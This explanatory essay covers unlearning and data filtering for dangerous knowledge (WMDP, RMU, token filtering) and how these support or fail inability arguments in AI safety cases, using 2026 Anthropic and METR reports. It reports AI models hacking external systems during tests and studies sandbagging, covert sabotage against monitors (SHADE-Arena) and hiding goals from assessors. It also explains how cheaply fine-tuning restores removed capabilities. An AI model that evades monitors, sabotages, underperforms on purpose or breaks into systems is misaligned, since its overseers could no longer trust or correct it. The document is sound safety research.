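Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. To measure whether it works, researchers need questions about dangerous subjects that are safe to publish. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) supplied 4,157 such questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four possible answers. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the set cost over $200,000 to develop. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes a somewhat smaller version with about 3,700 questions.

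The questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous knowledge, is close to it or is part of it. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. This is enough for an inability argument, which needs only the inference from low scores. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

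Their unlearning method works on a model's internal activity, the numbers that it computes at each layer while it reads a text. The researchers start with two copies of the model and keep one unchanged. They give the unchanged copy two prompts, such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and subtract its activity on the second from its activity on the first. The difference, h, is a direction that roughly stands for lacking the knowledge. They then train the other copy on two kinds of text to minimise a total loss:

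L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖M_new(x) − (M_old(x) + c × h)‖² over dangerous texts

L_retain = average of ‖M_new(x) − M_old(x)‖² over ordinary texts

M_new(x) and M_old(x) are the activity of the trained copy and the unchanged copy on a text x. The first part of the loss is small when the trained copy's activity on a virology paper matches the unchanged copy's activity after a push towards the novice. The second part is small when the two copies' activity matches on Wikipedia text. The number c sets the strength of the push, and α sets how much weight the loss gives to preserving everything else. A later form of the method, RMU, pushes the activity in a random direction instead.

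On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, unlearning cut the biology score from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, where guessing would give 25. The cybersecurity score fell from 42.9 to 24.9 per cent. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the model lost only 1.5 points, from 58.5 to 57.0. But it lost much more in neighbouring subjects, including a lot of the introductory virology and computer security that students and network administrators need.

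The removal looked robust at first. Li and colleagues searched automatically for prompts that would extract the answers to one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded on an ordinary 34-billion-parameter model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps.

But fine-tuning on as few as ten examples from unrelated subjects restores most of the dangerous capabilities of a model treated with RMU, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). Ten unrelated examples can't have taught the model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Like the password-locked models, the treated model had the ability but didn't show it.

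Newer methods are harder to reverse. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) treated Zephyr-7B with a standard unlearning method and then fine-tuned it on 60 samples of the removed biology text. The model then answered 63 per cent of the WMDP biology questions correctly, close to the 65.5 per cent that Li and colleagues had measured before any unlearning. With the paper's added protection, the figure was 36 per cent. That is a large improvement, though against a very small attack.

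### Filtering: keeping knowledge out of the training data

If developers leave a subject out of a model's training data, an attacker should have no knowledge of it to recover. Li and colleagues had decided against this approach partly because users could add the knowledge back by fine-tuning. To test how hard that would be, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, some with all documents included and others without those related to biological threats.

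Their filter has up to two stages. A language model first listed key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subjects. A program then searched the whole training set for those terms and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them. This cleared over 91 per cent of the documents with little computation. In the two-stage version, a small classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents then selected which of the rest to remove, since a paper on hospital hygiene may mention pathogens without being dangerous. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that contained two or more of the terms, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage.

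O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on these questions, so the researchers dropped the ones that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second, harder version, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss on tests of common sense, reading or academic subjects outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

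They then fine-tuned the models on the same kind of material that the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models trained on unfiltered data and given protective training afterwards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge, but it soon undid the protective training in the other models. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is therefore unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

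Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the knowledge in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When a filtered model could read the relevant summary, it answered well, much like an unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal activity is scrambled on harmful subjects, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summary.

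O'Brien and colleagues also taught some models false biology, to make them misinformed rather than just ignorant. This didn't noticeably help, and it often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that text that merely sounded like biology made the models better at guessing.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The attack on the filtered models used little computing power. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50, and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. They assume that 305 million tokens would restore the lost ability. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that their models substantially resisted the attack up to that amount, so the real cost could be higher. But they agree that 10,000 steps is not many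 in absolute terms, because someone who can run a hundred steps can easily run thousands.

They think suitable text would be harder to get than computing power. A collection of truly dangerous documents might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Nobody has measured how good the collection would have to be. An attacker also might not need the collection, because if an equally capable model trained on unfiltered text is free to download, filtering another model's training data does not hinder them.

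Protein models learn from amino acid sequences and help biologists predict how a mutation changes a protein. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models on data that left out viral proteins to varying degrees. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the filtering clearly reduced the ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins and hardly affected predictions for other proteins. Restoring the lost ability cost at most $79 in computing time, and most of the missing sequences are in public databases. However, the models learned little about a virus family from data on other families, so restricting access to data on the most dangerous viruses could help, at least for families whose sequences are not already public.

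### Stronger removal in 2026

A filter that classifies whole documents misses short passages on an unwanted subject in otherwise harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 picked up some French from scraps quoted in English documents. They instead used a classifier to mark each token that concerns the unwanted subject. The training software then either hides the marked tokens from the model or lets the model read them without learning to predict them. They filtered out medicine, as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to keep biology.

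Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one thirtieth when they filtered whole documents. The model lost a little knowledge of biology and nothing measurable in other subjects. To make it predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, an attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning as for a model treated with RMU. For document filtering the ratio was only 1.5, far below the tenfold advantage over protective training that O'Brien and colleagues had reported. The two studies used different models, protections and measures, so the ratios of 1.5 and ten don't contradict each other, but they make it unsafe to quote a single figure for how durable filtering is.

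In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in reverse on some of the removed medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The resulting model, with about a billion parameters, needed fine-tuning on 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's predictions, compared with 0.10 million for a model with document filtering alone and 0.23 million for one with token filtering. The advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest model to 20 in the largest. But fine-tuning undid every method they tried, and 2.09 million tokens is perhaps twenty books' worth of text.

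It is unclear whether these results would hold in models as large as those leading companies sell. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their original training, but Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more. Rathi and Radford also suggest that filtering might become less effective again at very large sizes, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

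Another approach lets the model learn the knowledge but confines it to a part that the developer can remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reserves some of a model's parameters for an unwanted subject and trains the model so that text on that subject changes mainly those parameters. Unlabelled text on the subject tended to change them too, so labelling mistakes did less harm than they do in filtering. In a model trained on Wikipedia, removing biology this way preserved more of the remaining knowledge than filtering did. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) later continued this line of work. Maiwald and colleagues note that one training run gives the developer two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else. An inability argument could then cover only the reduced model, and the developer would have to guard the complete one.

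### Whether removal protects against both dangers

Removing facts from a model helps against both misuse and misalignment when the facts are hard to find elsewhere, but giving the model a search tool affects the two risks differently. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find dangerous information online, so can its user, and the model then probably adds little. This somewhat reduces the concern about misuse but not about misalignment, because a misaligned model can use what it finds whether or not a person could have found it too.

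Even for misuse, this reassurance is limited, because a novice may find a paper but not understand it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote their 1,000 questions so that a non-expert with the summary could answer them easily. The filtered models' good scores therefore show that they can use a text, but not whether they can explain a difficult one to a novice. If they can, a novice could use them to learn a subject that the developer thought it had removed.

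General skills are harder to remove than facts. Clymer and colleagues observe that a model might bypass its developer's safeguards by persuading people to help it, which requires no particular fact. They suspect that such skills may be impossible to remove without damaging the model's ability to reason. The same is true of planning, and largely of programming, since a model must recognise a fault in code to repair it. Li and colleagues warned that removing cybersecurity knowledge could hurt defenders as much as attackers.

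Removing knowledge is therefore least practical in cybersecurity, where a single test can best cover both criminal misuse and misalignment. It is more promising in biology, where much of the danger depends on specialised facts. But if a misaligned model hires people to do the laboratory work, they may also supply the missing facts.

Developers could also remove knowledge that matters mainly to a misaligned model. Rathi and Radford suggest training models without texts about how companies test and monitor them, including the traps testers set to see whether a model will misbehave. A model that had read none of this might be worse at scheming. The suggestion is untested, and a deployed model could learn the same things from its instructions or from company documents. Removing these texts also wouldn't prevent misuse, since a criminal doesn't need the model to scheme.

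Filtering may not work at all on a model's dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments in which other researchers filtered out toxic text, which sometimes produced models that were easier to attack. They suspect that filtering suits precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not general dispositions, which a model can form without any particular document. Even if removing stories about rebellious machines did change a model's dispositions, that would support a trustworthiness argument, not an inability argument.

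Relearning is easier for a malicious user than for a misaligned model. A user with the weights can fine-tune them, while a model on its developer's servers normally can't retrain itself. But AI systems now help select the next model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write their list of key terms for filtering, and Rathi and Radford used Anthropic's Claude to label text for their classifiers. A misaligned model used this way could let through documents that should be removed, so the developer's inability argument would depend on another model's honesty.

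### Inability or control

Clymer and colleagues class both data filtering and unlearning as control measures. In their account, the developer erases the dangerous facts, then keeps checking whether the model has relearned them by fine-tuning it on related questions and testing its performance. If it has, the developer resets the model's memory or erases the facts again. This all requires the developer to control the model.

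If removing knowledge from a model counts as inability, the developer can claim that the model is safe even in a criminal's hands, whereas removal that counts as control can't justify publishing the weights and fails if somebody steals them. O'Brien and colleagues lean towards calling it inability in closed models, because a model that resists many kinds of tampering probably lacks the knowledge altogether. For open models, they describe filtering and circuit breaking as useful but breakable.

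Methods that ten unrelated examples can undo clearly count as control rather than inability, because someone who stole the model could remove them about as easily as they could remove refusals. Filtering comes closer to inability, since the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. Whether it comes close enough depends on the attacker. The barrier may be real for a novice who has no collection of documents and has never fine-tuned a model, but a state or a well-funded group would face only a small computing bill and some weeks of collecting papers. A developer who wants to call a filtered model unable should therefore specify which attackers the claim covers, and report what the model could do after fine-tuning and with access to the relevant papers.

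Clymer and colleagues rated the possible strength of knowledge removal as moderate at best. They thought it could work even on very capable systems, because some attacks need particular facts however intelligent the attacker is. One of their examples is an attack that requires knowing something about the target server's operating system. A model with no network access may well be stuck without that fact, but one that can send commands to the server may be able to find it.

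## What is left of both defences once the capability appears

By late 2026, leading models had acquired several of the capabilities that developers used to rely on them lacking. Clymer and colleagues had expected this in 2024, when they rated inability arguments as potentially strong but unlikely to work for very capable systems. A year later, Shah and colleagues warned that inability arguments might soon stop applying to misalignment. For the strongest models, the argument has since failed completely for hacking and largely failed for known biological weapons. It still holds in a narrower form for new weapons and for automated research.

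The fullest public record of this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company is reporting on its own products, although outsiders have reviewed parts of the record.

### Hacking

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Largely for this reason, Anthropic did not make the model generally available. It gave access to a few partners that maintain important software, on the condition that they use it only for cybersecurity.

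The finding meant that a safety case could no longer rely on the model being unable to hack, whether the concern was misuse or misalignment. Anthropic restricted access to a list of partners because of what users might do. It also reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before, to gain assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Restricting access does not protect those systems from the model, and the review would not have stopped a criminal from using the model.

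Anthropic's safety policy did not require the company to hold the model back. The policy covers sabotage by AI models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but not hacking as a separate danger. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds this omission odd.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. No user had asked for the attack, but a criminal with unrestricted access to the same models could have asked for a similar one. The skill OpenAI was measuring therefore mattered for both misuse and misalignment.

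Mowshowitz thinks that the break-in itself could count as intentional harm, but that most of what went wrong at OpenAI was incidental, including some corruption of the company's training process. A model that can't break into a server can't do so out of malice or out of eagerness to finish a task. Once an inability argument no longer holds, evidence that the model has no hostile aims can replace it only for break-ins motivated by malice.

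The disclosure also prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Mowshowitz, the company found that its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that they hacked real websites in three incidents. Nobody at Anthropic noticed at the time. A badly sealed test environment is a minor fault when the model lacks the skill to attack anything.

### Known biological weapons

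Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon with the potential for catastrophe. Under Anthropic's April 2026 wording, a model crossed the higher one if it could significantly help stronger groups, such as teams backed by experts, with new weapons that could do far more damage than the COVID-19 pandemic.

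For each test, Anthropic states what result it would regard as notable. The table compares these marks with the results for Mythos Preview.

| Test | Result that would be notable | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 (known weapons); a third of the experts, and at least three, give a 4 (new weapons) | Median of 2; nobody gave a 4 |
| Two long written tasks in virology | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
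| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.574 |
| Designing DNA fragments that assemble correctly and get past suppliers' safety screening | Success at both, for all 10 pathogens with one screening method, or for one pathogen with every method | Managed one or the other, but not reliably both |
| Biologists with the model write a protocol for recovering a virus | Fewer than 1.8 critical errors on average, out of 18 possible | 4.3 |
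| Biologists with the model plan a catastrophe | One plan that is credible and owes much to the model | None |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | Better than three-quarters of human specialists; better than the best of them | Passed the first mark but not the second |

The model reached most of the thresholds on the automated tests. It missed the one for DNA screening, where it did worse than two earlier Claude models, and the higher one for RNA sequences. It also fell short in both trials where biologists used it to produce a complete protocol or plan, but these trials were small. In the protocol trial, biologists who used the older Claude Opus 4.5 made 5.6 critical errors on average, while those who used the newer Opus 4.6 made 6.6. The newer model was probably not worse at virology. Each of these groups had only ten members, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete its 16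 hours of work while the other had three, so a difference of one error between them is weak evidence.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol by itself, with software tools. In five runs it made 4.0 critical errors on average, about as many as the biologists who used it. This is close to a shared test of misuse and misalignment, because the biologists using the model and the model alone attempted the same task under the same scoring, and both fell short. But it tests only the written part of the work, and nearly everyone in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues failed at the physical part.

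Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model crosses the lower threshold. It treated Mythos Preview as if it might, and kept strong safeguards on it. By September it had stopped hedging and judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

Safety cases for weaker models can still rely partly on inability. In February 2026, Anthropic gave its older Claude Sonnet 4 lighter protections than Opus 4.6 against the same danger, and its *Risk Report* (2026) from that month describes the older model as noticeably less capable in biology and chemistry. The inability argument no longer holds for Anthropic's best models, but the company still uses a version of it for a publicly available one.

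### New weapons, and a threshold that moved

Anthropic has maintained throughout 2026 that none of its models crosses the higher threshold, but the claim has become narrower. In February, it judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups trying to produce new weapons. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold either, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the June one isn't confined to new weapons. But a developer that makes the June statement can no longer rely on the general claim that its model has nothing to offer such groups.

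The wording of the threshold also changed. In April, Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help", because they make people more productive at most things. The company said it meant something larger, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out an updated threshold that, according to Mowshowitz, covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He accepts this as the main danger but worries that the new wording omits other routes to a new weapon.

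So when Anthropic reported in September and November that Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, its claim differed slightly from the one it made in April. The revised wording may well describe the danger better. But a developer that can reword a threshold as its models approach it has made its inability claim harder to refute, so outsiders should compare the wording of the threshold as well as the reported conclusions.

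The evidence for the claim comes mostly from experts' opinions of the model's output. The red team for Mythos Preview included more than a dozen experts, who found the model good at summarising research across several fields. They also found it overconfident, prone to overcomplicated designs, and bad at telling promising ideas from hopeless ones. Anthropic concluded that the model's judgement was too poor for it to replace an expert.

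Outside reviewers examined the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and agreed that the model probably fell short of the threshold. They thought the tests relied too heavily on a few people, since perhaps fewer than ten experts had taken part in some of them, and only three had assessed chemical weapons. They also suspected that one automated test, an RNA task, underrated the model. The model could use a million tokens, which cost about $50, while human specialists could spend two to three hours, which would cost several hundred dollars. An attacker who cared about the answer would be unlikely to stop at $50, so Anthropic should at least have shown how the score changed with a larger budget. The reviewers' main complaint was that Anthropic had not disclosed any preliminary outside assessment of the model's biological abilities, although it had sought one for other risks.

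By November the measurements had changed again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to work on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Assuming eight-hour days, that means participants worked more than seven times as fast with Mythos 5.2 as they could have without it. Yet no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

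These results show a large gain in speed and little sign that the model can replace an expert's judgement. Whether that counts as inability depends on what limits the attacker. A group that already has one good virologist may lack time more than judgement, and giving a sevenfold gain in speed to such a group is dangerous. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't cross the threshold, but he wants Anthropic to say what score would have crossed it. He also isn't convinced that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability before the model was in use.

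Anthropic presents all this as evidence about human attackers. Some of it also applies to a misaligned model, which would need the same judgement to design a new weapon for its own purposes. But a model that can hire people might also hire a virologist to supply that judgement.

### Automated research

Anthropic's claim that its model can't automate research explicitly addresses both misuse and misalignment. In its February risk report, Anthropic explains that very fast automated research could upset the balance of power within and between countries if people control it, or lead to catastrophes started by the AI systems themselves if they have dangerous goals. A model that can't automate research can't bring about either outcome.

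By the time of Opus 4.6, however, most of Anthropic's automated tests could no longer support this claim, because the model scored too high on them. In one test, which measures how much faster a model can make a piece of software run, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffolding and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental version. The standard test had therefore revealed less than half of the speed-up the model could achieve. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed better scaffolding and tools could make the model a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It conceded that this case was more tenuous than its case for any earlier model.

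METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence inadequate. The lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50 per cent. The survey would have given the same result if all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent, so it could not show that the risk was very low.

Five of the 16 had first given a different answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, but did not contact the people whose answers implied less risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, although it had only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. The form may also have influenced people's answers, since the crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect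 to see".

METR's more fundamental objection would apply even to a perfect survey. AI systems could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only choose the direction of the research. That would not be full automation, but progress might still become fast enough to cause the harms Anthropic describes. Replacing a researcher entirely is therefore too hard a task to serve as a proxy for the danger.

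Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. In March, METR (2026) had judged Anthropic's argument about sabotage similarly. It accepted the conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak, and it drew some of its confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident. This record of use is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it is available only after release, so it can't help a developer decide whether to release the next model unless that model is very similar.

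Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review under the terms of their arrangement, which both sides regarded as a pilot, but it did not do so and removed nothing from the review.

Two months after the risk report, Mythos Preview passed the marks for top human performance on every task in Anthropic's research tests. Anthropic wrote that these tests no longer provided evidence that a model was below the threshold. It relied instead on employees' reports of the model's mistakes and on the trend in its models' overall ability. That ability was improving faster than before, which could have meant that AI was already speeding up AI research, but Anthropic attributed the gain to other causes. It still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any previous model.

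That threshold was roughly a doubling in the pace of progress. In November, Mowshowitz cited a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. He rejects Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the threshold. METR's estimate can't settle whether it does, because the estimate covers all the AI in use at Anthropic and the company had by then also updated the threshold's wording. But if the April threshold were still in force, a factor of 1.9 would leave almost no margin of safety, and a factor of 3 would be well above the threshold.

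### Why Anthropic relies less on thresholds

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to decide which level of safeguards each model needed for each danger. Its documents therefore sorted tests by whether a result could "rule out" or "rule in" a threshold. An inability argument suited this system well, because the developer did not need the stronger safeguards if a test ruled the threshold out. Under the third version of the policy, Anthropic still has to say whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. It assesses ability, aims and safeguards together in regular risk reports, and uses each system card to say what a new model changes.

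Once a company has put strong safeguards on a model, the model's exact distance from the threshold matters less to the decision, and Anthropic says it may then examine the question in less detail. With Mythos Preview and known weapons, Anthropic could leave the question open and apply the safeguards anyway.

Anthropic also acknowledged that its most objective tests no longer gave clear results, which left it with noisy trends and the impressions of its own staff. Late in its work on Mythos Preview, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. Admitting such uncertainty in an assessment is more honest than stating firmly that a model lacks an ability.

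With this change, outsiders lose a fixed threshold they could check a company against. Policies with such thresholds were meant to commit a company in advance to taking a certain step if a model showed a certain ability. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the new version depends on flexibility and on the company making a "strong argument", so readers ultimately have to trust the company.

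Relying less on thresholds also makes most sense where a second line of defence exists. In February, the only measures Anthropic listed against new weapons were continued capability tests. For automated research, it listed such tests and checks for dangerous goals. Tests may show when an ability arrives, but they don't stop anyone from using it. The argument for safety on both dangers therefore still depended almost entirely on the judgement that the model lacked the ability, which Anthropic described as uncertain in one case and tenuous in the other. By September the position on weapons was better, because Anthropic was releasing the public version of its model with safeguards against biological misuse whether or not the model had crossed the higher threshold.

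### Separate defences for users and for the model

Once a model has the capability, the developer needs one set of defences against malicious users and another against the model itself. The defences against users are mainly filters and vetting. Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic has sold its strongest model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same model, but Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, so anyone may use it. Organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

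The same weights are therefore safe or dangerous depending on who has access and which filters are running, and an inability argument was supposed to make both irrelevant. Filters also block useful work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because skilled attackers can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Vetting customers is hard for a similar reason, since a dangerous customer may well be a real scientist. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development.

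A safeguard also works only while it is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. The lapse would have been harmless if the model lacked the knowledge to help, but it removed part of the defence for a model that relies on its filters. The developer could then have kept publishing the same safety argument without knowing that it was false.

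None of this protects a company from its own model. Filtering questions about viruses doesn't stop a coding agent from planting a flaw in the company's software, and neither does vetting users, because the agent already has an account. In February, Anthropic relied on evidence about the goals of its model, Opus 4.6, and on supervision of the model's work to address this danger. It argued that its training was unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals, because earlier models trained in much the same way had shown no sign of them in wide use. It had tested Opus 4.6 in simulated scenarios and examined its internal activity, and had found no such goals. It also argued that monitoring and security would probably catch the model before it could complete the many hard steps needed to cause a catastrophe.

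If a model turns out to have a capability that its developer thought it lacked, the arguments against misuse and misalignment fail together. Separate defences against each cost more than a single test, but one can fail without the other. A customer who tricks a filter does not give the company's coding agent hostile aims, and poor supervision of that agent does not help customers get past the filter.

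Both defences still depend on the security of the weights. Someone who steals them escapes the filters, the vetting and the supervision, and can change the model's aims by fine-tuning. Security therefore takes over part of the role that the model's inability used to play.

### Smaller claims of inability inside the new defences

Developers who give up the claim that a model can't cause harm still make narrower claims of inability. Their safety cases depend heavily on the claims that users can't get past the safeguards and that the model can't deceive the people who assess its aims.

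The first claim is that safeguards will stop people from misusing a capable model. Developers test this much as they test inability. They hire experts to attack the safeguards, pay outsiders who find a way through, and conclude from repeated failures that real attackers would probably fail too. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests safeguards from outside, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a way past those of every system it had tested. The absolute claim is therefore false for those systems, and developers must instead argue that getting through takes more skill and time than most attackers have.

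In that form it has several of the original argument's weaknesses. Testers may miss a method that an attacker finds, and an attack that fails today may succeed next month. If one person publishes a prompt that works on nearly every question, everyone who reads it has the same access, so the effort of the average attacker no longer matters. Anthropic therefore searches for publicly shared prompts of this kind and tries to block them quickly.

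Hidden ability is less of a problem for this claim because a human tester who earns a reward for breaking a filter has no reason to hold back, though an AI tester might. The developer can also repair a filter within days of learning about a gap, as long as the model runs only on its own servers. Restoring an inability argument would mean removing a capability from the finished model, which is much harder.

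The second claim appears in Anthropic's February report. An assessment of a model's aims is of little use if the model can hide them, so Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the assessment. The trustworthiness argument therefore contains a small inability argument, which relies on the same kind of tests as other inability arguments.

In the main test, SHADE-Arena, evaluators told the model to complete a suspicious side task while appearing to work only on an ordinary one. It succeeded 18 per cent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic inferred that a model this skilled with a real hidden goal would almost certainly get caught. The inference is sound for a model that pursues its goal constantly. If each attempt is independent, the chance of getting away with ten in a row is 0.18^10, or less than one in 20 million.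 But a model might wait for one occasion that matters and act only then, which would give it an 18 per cent chance of success.

Anthropic's second test for this was meant to measure whether a model can misbehave so rarely that the behaviour never shows up in testing. The evaluators could not get Opus 4.6 to make a proper attempt, and Anthropic said it had no confidence in the result, so the argument lacked the evidence it most needed. The first test was also weaker than it could have been, because the evaluators improved their prompts but did not fine-tune the model for the task, and they had no human scores for comparison.

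The model might also have underperformed on purpose. Anthropic considered this unlikely in programming and mathematics, because it had trained the model heavily to do well in both. It admitted that sandbagging was harder to rule out in tests of sabotage, where it relied on its earlier claim that its training was unlikely to produce a model with hidden goals. This makes the argument partly circular. Anthropic trusts its assessment of the model's aims because the model is too unskilled to deceive it, and trusts the low scores for deception partly because the model probably has no bad aims.

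The argument is not fully circular, because the evidence from earlier models doesn't depend on these tests. Anthropic also checked its methods on models it had deliberately made to misbehave. In one exercise, an automated investigator identified the odd behaviour in 7 of 10 cases. In another, a person working with such an investigator found all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't flag either of the two that they hadn't. These results support the claim that the assessors are good at finding bad aims, which is different from the claim that the model is bad at hiding them. But the models in these exercises were weaker than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had made only one group of them hard to expose. In one of the three cases that the first exercise missed, the model quietly did poor research, which an observer could mistake for a lack of skill.

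By August, this kind of inability had become Anthropic's first argument about misalignment. Its report that month claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Mowshowitz notes that, by Anthropic's own account, many of the report's other claims fail if this one is false. He thinks it is probably true for now, but objects that the evidence comes from evaluations, where a model with strong covert abilities might recognise the test and conceal them. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that these abilities may be stronger than it believes. It also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

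The smaller claims therefore keep most of the weaknesses of the original argument and lose its main advantage, which was that the same evidence covered both misuse and misalignment. Evidence that customers can't get past a filter doesn't show whether a model can deceive its developer, and a model that is very bad at deception may still be very useful to a criminal planning an attack. Failures of the filter are also easier to discover. An attacker who gets past it usually leaves a record of the conversation, which the developer can find later if it keeps and searches its logs. If a model had become able to hide its aims, its assessment would look the same as that of a model with nothing to hide.
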